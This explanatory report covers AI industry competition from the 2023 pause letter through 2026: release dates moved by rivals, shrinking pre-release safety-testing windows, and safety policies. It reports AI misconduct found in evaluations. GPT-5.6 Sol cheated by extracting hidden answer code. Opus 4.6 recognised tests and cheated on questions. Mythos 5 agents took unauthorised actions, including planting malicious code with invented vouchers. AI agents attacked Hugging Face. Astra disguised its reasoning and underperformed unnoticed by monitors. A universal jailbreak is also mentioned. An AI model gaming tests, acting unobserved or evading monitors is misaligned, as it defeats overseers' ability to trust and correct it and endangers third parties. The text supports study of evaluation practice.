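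Policy offers a better answer to Amodei's question, and his argument against the 2023 pause does not address it. Nobody needs a model capable of deception to decide which training runs a company must report, who may inspect them, or how one company can check that another has stopped. Amodei's own plan depends on outside evaluators, government support for coordination between companies, and some way of checking that other countries comply. The institute recommended audits and compute tracking in April 2023. If developers and governments had started then, they would have had more than three years to find out what works.

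They could have begun without a pause. The institute hoped a pause would focus political attention, and perhaps it would have, but six months is very little time to pass laws. "No new laws have passed," Marcus complained in September, in a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). A pause might have produced more modest results, such as an agreed way of measuring training compute, a list of tests to run before and after training, and some practice in letting outsiders check. These would have done little to make GPT-4's successors safe, but would have made the next proposal to slow down much easier to carry out.

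Anthropic's documents for investors show that it also had commercial reasons to dislike a pause in 2023. In them, it predicted that its planned models could "begin to automate large portions of the economy". If it believed this, it had good reason to want governments to start preparing early, even though the models of the time were weak.

### No agreement, but a public argument

The letter failed as an agreement. No developer paused because of it, and no government imposed a moratorium. The institute had collected thousands of signatures but no commitment from the companies that would have had to pause. It believed that these companies would like a pause but felt too much competitive pressure. If so, it might have done better to ask each for a promise that took effect only when all the others had signed, which would at least have tested Pichai's excuse.

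The institute's precedent was the Asilomar conference of 1975, where scientists who had halted experiments with recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming them. But those scientists had no investors waiting for a product, and a laboratory that stopped did not lose customers to one that continued.

The effect on public debate was larger, though hard to separate from the effect of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) credited the letter with making it normal to express deep fears about AI, and noted that the White House had since obtained safety commitments from technology companies and that Britain was preparing a summit on frontier AI. The institute also pointed to congressional hearings and a stronger draft of the EU's AI law. Most of this evidence shows only that these events followed the letter. A few links are direct. UNESCO cited the letter when it urged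 governments to adopt its ethical framework faster, and at the May hearing Senator Josh Hawley asked the witnesses, including Altman, whether they supported the six-month moratorium.

Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, accused the letter's authors of "virtue signaling" and thought they had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade. Peter Reiner, a signatory whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed, believed that the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious and that they had slowed down, though he admitted that it was impossible to know.

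On May 30 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but it did not commit them to any action. The open letter may have made it easier for them to voice that fear in public, but they still would not accept a limit on training. By September Aguirre spoke of "slowing down" AI rather than pausing it, and put his hopes in the British summit. The companies' employees took up the subject in a statement in July 2026.

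## Release dates that moved when a rival launched, 2025–2026

Companies rarely admit that a competitor has changed their plans. Sam Altman did so in January 2025, and a leaked memo later that year showed him reorganising OpenAI in response to another competitor's success. In 2026 frontier models came out so often that it became hard to tell whether a release was timed to answer a rival's or just happened to coincide with it.

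### DeepSeek's R1 and a promise to hurry

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight *reasoning model*, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. It did nearly as well as OpenAI's best public model at a much lower price. Altman replied on January 28 in a post that BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* reproduced. He called R1 impressive for the price, said it was "legit invigorating to have a new competitor", and added, "we will pull up some releases."

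Three days later OpenAI released o3-mini, but Altman had already written on January 17, before R1 came out, that it would launch in about two weeks. OpenAI released deep research, a tool that writes long reports from web sources, on February 2, and GPT-4.5 on February 27. Altman's post did not name the releases he meant. BGR guessed that he was thinking of the full o3 model, which OpenAI had unveiled in December. According to dates compiled by Epoch AI, o3 did not reach customers until April 16.

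The chief executive clearly said he intended to move launches, but we can't show that he moved any. He also had a reason to exaggerate, because customers tempted by a cheap rival might wait if they expected something better within weeks.

R1 may have changed OpenAI's products more than its dates. The new o3-mini showed users its reasoning, as R1 did, according to Thurrott's *Sam Altman Discusses DeepSeek and its Impact on OpenAI*. Altman told Reddit users that OpenAI would keep "less of a lead than we did in previous years" and had been on the wrong side of history about open source. OpenAI did not rush to release its gpt-oss open-weight models, which it published in August, more than six months after R1.

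### Gemini 3 and OpenAI's "code red"

Google released Gemini 3 on November 18, 2025. On December 1, Altman sent OpenAI's staff a memo declaring a "code red", the phrase Google had reportedly used about ChatGPT three years earlier. "We are at a critical time for ChatGPT," he wrote, according to *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025), which cites The Information. Bloomberg confirmed the memo with its own sources in *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025).

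Altman postponed advertising, AI agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Declares ‘Code Red’ Alert*. He also told teams to pause work on AGI and the video app Sora, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Keegan's *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini*. These delays are better evidence of pressure than the memo's wording, because OpenAI was counting on advertising revenue to help it break even by 2030. If the Journal was right about AGI, competition for customers also took people away from the work that would matter most in a race to build it first.

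OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, and accounts differ on whether Gemini 3 affected the date. Windows Central's *OpenAI is racing to give ChatGPT a flashy upgrade* cites a report by Tom Warren of The Verge that OpenAI had planned the launch for later in December but moved it up to December 9 under pressure from competitors. OpenAI's executives told reporters it would be incorrect to see GPT-5.2 as a response to Gemini 3, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025). Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, said the code red had helped, but "that's not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". Test customers had already had the model for several weeks, according to Kahn's *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (2025).

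These accounts are largely compatible, because OpenAI could not have built a frontier model in ten days but could have released a finished one early. In the memo, Altman promised staff a new reasoning model the following week, so OpenAI had probably already chosen that week when the code red began. But Gemini 3 had been out for almost two weeks by then and could have influenced the choice. If Warren's sources were right that the original date was also in December, the launch moved by at most 20 days.

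With GPT-5.2, OpenAI regained the lead from Google after 23 days on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 tests. GPT-5.2 scored 153.8 points and Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.4, a difference much smaller than the uncertainty in either score.

OpenAI's code red was also less exceptional than it sounded. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared 'Code Red' Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025), Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, described it as a way to focus staff on one topic. *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) reports that DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude had prompted earlier ones. The one over DeepSeek makes it more likely that Altman's promise in January had some effect inside the company.

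### Why a rival's launch hurts

OpenAI mainly feared losing customers. A business that buys access by the token can easily send some of its requests to another developer's model, and a subscriber can cancel at the end of the month. Google's Gemini app had grown from 450 million monthly users in July 2025 to 650 million, while ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that OpenAI's share of the business market had fallen to 27%, behind Anthropic's 40%. OpenAI disputed the figures and pointed out that Menlo had invested in Anthropic. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and colleagues that OpenAI's business of selling developers access to its models would collapse if Google's models became better.

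Altman soon said that Gemini 3 had hurt ChatGPT's numbers less than he had feared, according to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*. But he believes in reacting to competitors before the damage is visible, and has compared this to fighting a pandemic early.

Public rankings show which developers have fallen behind. One of Artificial Analysis' founders told a conference in June 2026 that Nvidia, Anthropic and Google had all cited the firm's results at recent launches (Conffab, *State of the AI Model Landscape*, 2026). That September, Meta's new Muse Spark 1.3 overtook every Google model on the firm's index, and Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, posted "gemini who?" (Shao, *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*, 2026). Rankings can also expose a poor release. Google's May 2025 update of Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than the March version on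 some tests, and Google had to fix it in June (Artificial Analysis, *Overview of Google I/O benchmarking results*, 2025).

The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that when the model took first place in February 2026, it also cost less than half as much to run as its rivals. A developer with a worse and more expensive model has to cut its price or replace the model.

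Developers also compete for investors. At the time of the code red, OpenAI had signed deals worth $1.4 trillion and hoped to raise another $100 billion. A company preparing to sell shares, as Anthropic was in 2026, would also like to be ahead of its rivals when investors decide what to pay. But a planned share sale can also slow a company down. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, mentions a cynical explanation for the lull of August 2026, that developers wanted to cut their spending before going public.

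### The crowded calendar of 2026

The evidence for 2026 is mostly launch dates. The newsletter codingwithroby counted five major launches in sixteen days of July. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 returned on July 1, xAI's Grok 4.5 came out on July 8, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 came out on July 9, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 followed on July 16.

The US government affected two of those dates. Anthropic first released Fable 5 on June 9 but withdrew it three days later because of export controls. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to about twenty vetted organisations on June 26 and released it to everyone only after a Commerce Department review, according to Analytics Vidhya's *July 2026 AI Releases* (2026). The July 9 launch is therefore weak evidence of how OpenAI was reacting to xAI or Meta.

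Launches also cluster by chance. If five developers each launched a major model every 65 days and ignored each other, any given launch would still have about a 60% chance of falling within a week of a rival's.

Releases clustered again in early September. Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash on September 2 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the next day, the same week that Muse Spark 1.3 came out. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), GPT-6 Astra tied with Claude Fable 5.1 for first place on the Intelligence Index, six points above GPT-5.6 Sol.

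Google's delay in releasing its flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, suggests that pressure from rivals does not always bring launches forward. Sundar Pichai had promised it for June, and by early September Google's best model ranked tenth on the index. Shao, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Google had discarded several versions because they did not improve enough on the cheaper Flash models. Releasing a weak flagship would probably have done more harm than releasing none.

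Google then released four Gemini 4 models in the seven weeks to November 18. In July it had said it would move to monthly releases, which Aragon Research, in *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2*, interpreted as matching its competitors' speed. If that is right, rivalry influenced Google's whole schedule, and looking for individual launches that moved would miss that influence.

The last of the four, Gemini 4 Neon, came out a day after Artificial Analysis reported on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in the same month. As with Bing and Bard in 2023, one day is too short to build a product in response, but a company with a finished model can choose when to release it.

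| Episode | Best evidence | What it supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI after R1 | Altman's public promise | OpenAI meant to release sooner, but no particular launch is known to have moved |
| OpenAI after Gemini 3 | Leaked memo and unnamed sources, with public denials about the launch | OpenAI changed its priorities, and GPT-5.2 may have come up to 20 days early |
| July 2026 cluster | Timing alone | Very little, because government decisions affected two of the dates |
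| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Timing alone | Very little |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | An announced monthly schedule and an analyst's interpretation | Rivals may have influenced Google's general pace |
| GPT-6.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | Timing alone | Very little |

### Counting the days between OpenAI's models

If competition had sped up releases in general, the time between one developer's models should have shrunk. The OpenAI dates below come from Epoch AI up to GPT-5.5, and after that from the launches described above. They exclude the mini, Pro and coding versions.

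| Model | Public release | Days since the previous model | Epoch AI score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | – | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 13, 2025 | 98 | 149.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 11, 2025 | 28 | 153.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 5, 2026 | 84 | 156.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 23, 2026 | 49 | 158.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 9, 2026 | 77 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3, 2026 | 56 | – |

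The six gaps total 392 days, an average of about 65. GPT-6.2 Astra followed about 75 days later. The gap before GPT-5.2 was by far the shortest, which fits Warren's report that OpenAI brought that launch forward.

Whether OpenAI's releases sped up after GPT-5 depends on which earlier models are counted. Its main reasoning models before GPT-5 came out in September and December 2024 and in April 2025. The gaps up to GPT-5 were 96, 120 and 113 days, an average of 110, which makes OpenAI seem to have become much faster since. In those months it was also selling GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1, models without the long reasoning step. Counting them lowers the earlier average to 66 days, and the acceleration disappears. Their inclusion is reasonable because GPT-5 combined the two product lines by automatically choosing a suitable model for each question, as Hall describes in *Next ChatGPT upgrade imminent following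 ‘code red’ declaration*.

The lead among AI developers changes quickly. GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's index for 352 days, but from February 2024 to June 2026 seventeen models took first place, with a median stay of about seven weeks. The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) describes the leading developers passing each other every month or two, with none able to stay ahead. The lead can change this often without anyone rushing a release, as long as several developers of similar ability each launch a few times a year.

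### Other reasons for frequent launches

Some of the new models are small updates. GPT-5.1 scored no higher than GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI gained 7.3 points in the 233 days from o1 to GPT-5, with two main launches, and 8.6 points in the 259 days from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, with four. Its rate of improvement rose from about 11 points a year to 12, a difference well within the index's margin of error. For the whole frontier, Epoch AI found steady growth of 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI was launching models more often, with smaller gains per launch, but its overall progress did not clearly speed up. GPT-6 Astra is an exception, with a large gain of six points on Artificial Analysis' index.

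Developers that release only small updates may still be racing, because a rival's lead gives them a reason to release whatever improvement is ready instead of saving it for a bigger launch. This is a milder form of hurry than building a whole new model faster, but staff still have to prepare and test more launches.

AI may also be speeding up AI research. In June 2026 Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, argued that if AI could improve itself even a little, releases should become more frequent, and that they were doing so only at Anthropic and OpenAI. *Plotting AI model release cadence* tested this by counting major releases since early 2023. It found 13 for Anthropic, 11 for OpenAI, 8 for Google, 7 for Meta and 5 for DeepSeek, with the pace increasing only at Anthropic and OpenAI. This fits Mollick's explanation, but competition could also explain it, since the two companies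 were competing hard for the same business customers.

Google released four Flash models between May and September 2026, an average of 35 days apart. It said that AI agents running in long loops had helped to refine the latest one, but Flash models are also cheaper to modify, which lets several teams try different ideas at once.

Reviews during staged releases lengthen the gaps between public launches. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to vetted users 64 days after GPT-5.5 and to the public after 77 days. Such reviews cannot explain a faster schedule, though they can bunch launches together when several approvals arrive at about the same time.

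### Lower prices and larger bills

Users benefit considerably from this competition. GPT-6 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.1 on the Intelligence Index at $3.26 per task, compared with $7.63. Shao describes a test of coding agents in which Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 each succeeded about 74% of the time, at average costs of $2.36 and $11.84. According to a Google table reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, Google also charges a quarter less per token for Gemini 4 Neon than for the slightly weaker Gemini 4 Carbon, introduced three weeks earlier. In its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Stanford HAI expects more competition over cost and reliability because the best models have become so similar in ability.

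Customers who always move to the newest model may pay more. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same price per token as the version it replaced three weeks earlier, but it cost about 40% more per task because it did more work on each one. GPT-6 Astra cost about 60% more per task than GPT-5.6 Sol.

An earlier launch can also bring safety improvements sooner. OpenAI said GPT-5.2 responded better than its earlier models to users at risk of self-harm or of becoming emotionally dependent on the chatbot. If competition did bring the launch forward by a week or two, those users benefited, provided OpenAI had not shortened its testing to meet the release date.

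## How much time companies leave for safety testing

Companies announce release dates but seldom say how long they tested a model first. Most of the public evidence comes from testers who talked to journalists and from outside evaluators whose reports mention how much time they had.

A company's own staff do most of the testing. OpenAI also asks specialists to try its models on tasks from their fields, and it lets independent organisations run evaluations and has some of those organisations review its methods. Two of the best-known independent testers are METR, a non-profit that measures how much work AI models can do alone, and Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive people. The British and American governments have their own testing bodies, the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

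The periods below are hard to compare, because each applies only to the testers in that row.

| Model | Release | Testers | Reported time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | OpenAI's testers | six months |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | OpenAI's safety staff | one week for tests of catastrophic risks |
| o3 | April 2025 | Some staff and outside testers | less than a week |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | three weeks, with an earlier version |
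| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | four weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | three working days, with an early version |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Apollo Research | less than two weeks, with early versions |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | US government and vetted users | 13 days between limited and public release |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026, to selected users | AISI | none |

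### OpenAI's tests from GPT-4 to GPT-5

OpenAI gave testers six months with GPT-4, and they found some worrying abilities only after two months, according to a Financial Times report that TechBriefly (2025) summarised. Testers given only a week would have missed those abilities, unless better tools let them do two months' work in that time.

The first report of a much shorter testing period concerned GPT-4o. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI's safety staff had squeezed new tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet the model's May launch date. The company had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

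In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its models. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* reports that the newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, and that some of those testing o3 had less than a week. According to Windows Central, one of them said the company had tested more thoroughly when the technology was less important, and called the new approach "a recipe for disaster".

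The same tester thought OpenAI was hurrying because of demand for the model. Other sources said it wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Demand alone would not show a race, since a company without rivals would also want to sell a popular product sooner.

OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating tests. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are".

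Comparing six months with a few days probably exaggerates the change, because it sets a long period for one model against the shortest for another. Swan reports in *Safety Versus Profits* that METR had three weeks with o3 and warned that more thorough work would probably reveal further abilities or risks. OpenAI had also unveiled o3 in December, so its own staff had almost four months with some version of it.

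METR tested an earlier *checkpoint* of o3, a version saved during training. A former OpenAI employee told the Financial Times that it was bad practice to test a different version from the one the company would release. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were "basically identical" to the final product. If so, the test results also apply to the released model, but an outsider can confirm this only by testing both versions.

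A developer can test how much a model could help somebody make a biological weapon by giving a copy extra training in the subject and seeing how capable it becomes. OpenAI had committed to doing this, but Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, suspected that it was not fully doing so for its most advanced models. The extra training takes much longer than questioning the finished model, so skipping it would save a lot of time.

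At least one evaluator, METR, got better access after the Financial Times story. It received GPT-5 four weeks before the model's release in August 2025, a week more than it had with o3. It also learned more, because OpenAI let it see the model's reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains that an AI review of this reasoning found many cases of cheating and helped to establish that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

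### Models released before their system cards

OpenAI published the system card for GPT-4o in August 2024, almost three months after releasing the model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short card about three weeks later. Google explained that the March release had been experimental, a label it had also used for Bard. OpenAI published no card for GPT-4.1, saying the model was not cutting-edge. Swan also complained that Meta's card for Llama 4 was vague and that xAI still had no card for Grok 3, released in February.

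xAI published the missing card for Grok 4 on August 20, 2025, six weeks after the launch. It included results from tests for deception and for knowledge useful in making biological weapons. A late card can mean that the company tested in time and wrote up the results slowly, or that it tested after the release. Customers who used Grok 4 during those six weeks could not tell which.

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 is more than 200 pages long, but an important part of the safety case came later. Anthropic's safety policy required extra safeguards for any model that could fully replace a junior researcher at the company. Opus 4.6's test scores were roughly at the level where Anthropic could no longer easily rule this out, so the company relied mainly on the opinions of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could do the whole job.

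Because this judgment was uncertain, Anthropic had promised a separate analysis of whether the model might sabotage its work. Anthropic published the *Sabotage Risk Report* on February 10, several days after the launch, and METR (2026) completed an outside review in March. Anthropic may have done much of the analysis earlier, but METR's criticism came too late to influence the decision to release the model.

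### Shorter access and harder tests in 2026

AISI had three working days with an early version of Opus 4.6, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). It tested whether the model would sabotage AI safety research and found no instances of sabotage. It warned that a model might do so very rarely, or only when confident that it wouldn't be caught. Shown two conversations, one of them a test, Opus 4.6 identified the test 80% of the time, compared with 72% for the previous model.

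Apollo Research received one checkpoint of Anthropic's model on January 24 and another on January 26. It saw no extreme misbehaviour, but the model often remarked that it was being tested, and a model that recognises a test may behave well only for that test. Apollo thought it would learn little without substantial further experiments, which would have taken a long time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. Anthropic was honest about this and published Apollo's statement that the work should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment, but it released the model without an assessment from one of the main outside groups it had asked.

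In April 2026, AISI's experts found a *universal jailbreak* for GPT-5.5 in six hours. A universal jailbreak is a way around a model's safeguards that works for many kinds of dangerous request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix, but AISI could not verify the final safeguards before release, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). If a second attempt had also taken only hours, a very short delay could have given the public independent evidence of whether the fix worked.

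By July some testers were getting days with new models instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Several evaluators often had to share one connection to the model, and its usage cap kept them from running large tests in the time they had. Testing was also getting more expensive because harder tests use more compute. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said a company had asked for a cybersecurity test that used serious, unpublished software flaws. Each flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the other buyers include the Russian and North Korean governments.

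Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, blamed the short periods and limited access on companies letting evaluators in voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," Chan told Axios. The evidence could be biased in either direction, because evaluators who want access to the next model have a reason not to complain, while the people who contact journalists may have had an unusually bad experience.

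METR tried to estimate the length of software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. OpenAI gave METR a version without some of the usual restrictions, along with the model's unedited reasoning. But Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested the same way, a problem that more testing time would not have solved. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

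The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted attempts with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR (2026) did not consider any of these a robust measurement. It still judged that Sol was not far beyond other models, partly based on test scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information, though METR said the company's review had not changed any of its conclusions.

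### Whether government testing has added time

The Commerce Department's review delayed the public release of GPT-5.6, which came 13 days after vetted organisations got the model. Thirteen days is longer than AISI had with Opus 4.6, but the public cannot tell how much testing officials did. The Trump administration has not published its framework for such reviews, though groups from the left and right have asked it to, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Lawfare reported in October that the framework would give the government access up to 30 days before release, about as long as METR had with GPT-5.

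A longer wait before release does not guarantee better testing. In June the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) commented on a proposal to require a CAISI evaluation before release. Under the proposal, CAISI could not have blocked a model, and a company could have released it if CAISI missed the deadline. If CAISI had too few testers, such a rule would delay every launch and reveal little about the models.

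Anthropic gave Britain's AISI no time to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before releasing it to selected US organisations on September 1. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic did not explain the decision, but saving time seems an unlikely reason because the company gave comparable American organisations access. British officials feared that American AI companies were becoming protectionist.

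AISI could still study Claude Fable 5.1, which has the same underlying model and was released to the public by Anthropic on the same day. But Fable blocks some of the sensitive work that Mythos allows. Testing after launch is also too late to improve the safeguards before release, as government testers did for earlier Claude models, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026).

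After its AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test in July, OpenAI introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before employees can use it widely. A period of restricted internal use follows these tests, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The company had also delayed Astra's release because the model was skilled at cyberattacks, The Next Web (2026) reported. So OpenAI sometimes takes longer when it has found a specific danger, even with rivals close behind.

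### What more time would have caught

OpenAI's claim that automation saves time is plausible. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran about 2,400 automated investigations in which one AI model tried to provoke bad behaviour and graded the results. People would need far longer to do the same.

Even thousands of tests can miss a rare fault. If a fault appears in one conversation out of 100,000, a set of 2,400 test conversations has about a 2% chance of including it, but a service that handles a million conversations a day would produce it about ten times daily. Automated investigators improve the odds by deliberately searching for faults, but Anthropic still expects them to miss some very rare ones.

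Automation can also make the tests less trustworthy. Anthropic's staff used Opus 4.6 "under time pressure" to repair the software that was testing it. A model with harmful goals could have used that work to hide its abilities. Anthropic thought this risk was small for Opus 4.6, but warned that teams with little time might accept code changes they did not fully understand.

The best evidence that a short test let a fault through comes from GPT-4o. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2024 that safety staff had worked 20-hour days before the launch and had no time to check their results. A later analysis found that the model was more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed, and some employees thought they could have fixed this before release if they'd had more time. The system card OpenAI had published in August, however, rated persuasion as only a borderline medium risk,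 which the company's policy permitted.

xAI could have caught one of Grok 4's faults in an afternoon. Within days of the launch, users noticed that the model sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. They also found that it could give its surname as "Hitler". xAI explained that the model had searched the internet and found jokes about an earlier version of Grok, whose posts praising Hitler had appeared only the day before the launch. No amount of earlier testing would have revealed that problem, but a delay of a few days might have.

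In other cases the company lacked the right test or ignored a warning. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users and agreed with bad ideas. Some expert testers had told the company beforehand that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and its other results looked good, so it released the update.

AISI's testing of Claude Mythos 5, the predecessor of Mythos 5.1, also depended more on the setup than on time. The institute gave AI agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks. It recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of those actions. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented people to vouch for it. At that rate, thirty runs would reveal at least one case of unauthorised action more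 than 90% of the time, so testers could find the fault quickly, but only if they thought to create the conditions for it.

Companies also correct their published results after release. OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's scores on a health test 19 days after launch because it had configured the test wrongly. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 had cheated on more questions than the company first reported, though the corrections changed the model's scores by no more than a quarter of a point. More checking time would probably have caught these errors, but they are too minor to show that either company should have waited.

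The pattern somewhat supports Armstrong's prediction that a developer takes less care when the runner-up is close. OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4 when it had a clear lead. After DeepSeek and Google had nearly caught up, it gave some testers less than a week with o3. OpenAI's testing tools improved over the same two years, which could explain part of the difference. GPT-6 Astra is a counterexample, since OpenAI delayed it and added checks even though the model only tied for first place at launch.

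Testers may also learn less from a day of testing than they used to. They often look for deception by reading a model's reasoning, as METR did with GPT-5. OpenAI tested whether its models could change how their reasoning looked when instructed to, for example by writing about something unrelated to the question. For reasoning of similar length, Astra succeeded 61% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16% and GPT-5.5 2%. Astra could also do badly on a test without OpenAI's monitors noticing, when told to do so. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid complex reasoning inside ordinary text, and overall it was less likely than Sol to break safety rules. But if a later model tried to deceive its testers, another week of reading its reasoning might not help them much.

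Longer testing just before release would also miss dangers that arise earlier in development. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which came from an earlier stage of development. It therefore recommends embedded evaluators.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a minimum wait before a company can use a new model, even internally, for anything except testing. It suggests starting at 10 days and perhaps rising to 90, because problems involving memory, long tasks or large groups of agents take longer to appear. Training could continue during the wait. OpenAI has recently released a main model about every 65 days, so with a 90-day wait it would often have two models in testing at once. It could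 still release models as often as before, but each would come into use up to three months later.

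## How rivals shape company safety policies

Frontier developers use safety policies to set their requirements in advance, rather than deciding how careful to be as each launch date approaches. Competition can strengthen or weaken these policies. A company may copy a rival's safeguard because staff and customers like it, or lower its own requirements because a rival has none.

### The race to the top

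Dario Amodei uses the term "race to the top" for the way a careful company is supposed to improve its rivals. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), such a company publishes safety techniques that rivals can adopt, its good practices attract researchers whom rivals also want to hire, and its risk reports help the public oversee the whole industry.

Amodei gives the most detail about hiring. Many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of one of its responsible practices, and he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He writes that, almost without fail, those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates give it as their reason. He does not name a practice or a company, so outsiders cannot check the claim. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that people may praise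 a practice mainly to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about what recruits want.

If hiring works this way, it should spread practices that recruits can easily see and that cost less than losing good researchers, such as publishing a safety policy. Delaying a profitable model by six months costs much more, so a rival might prefer to lose the researchers.

Amodei admits that a leading company does more to raise its rivals' safety standards but also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore pushes its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety, which is a bad trade-off if even Anthropic's standards are too low. Amodei also grants that this "race to the top" on safety works to some extent for a company that is behind. Anthropic could therefore give up its lead and keep some of its influence, though nobody knows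 how much.

### Rivals, governments and the spread of safety policies

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

OpenAI published a safety policy in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, both using Anthropic's basic design. The race to the top could explain this, but the British government had also asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and its guidance recommended the same design.

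Governments had more influence on the companies that adopted safety policies later. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the first ten days of that February, and xAI published a draft. The timing suggests they were responding to the summit deadline, since a company that wanted a policy to attract recruits would have had no reason to wait for it.

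Anthropic supplied the idea, and governments did much to spread it and later wrote it into law. GovAI describes the frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. California's law makes large developers publish and follow a framework, but lets them decide most of what the framework requires.

In the Seoul promise, companies agreed that, in the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep the risk below their thresholds. The promise made no exception for what rivals did, though each company set its own thresholds.

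### OpenAI's clause about rivals

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. It sets two thresholds, High and Critical, and requires specific safeguards for a model that reaches either one.

The 2025 version also allows for competition. If another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements", OpenAI wrote when it announced the change. It set four conditions:

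- OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the risk has changed.
- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
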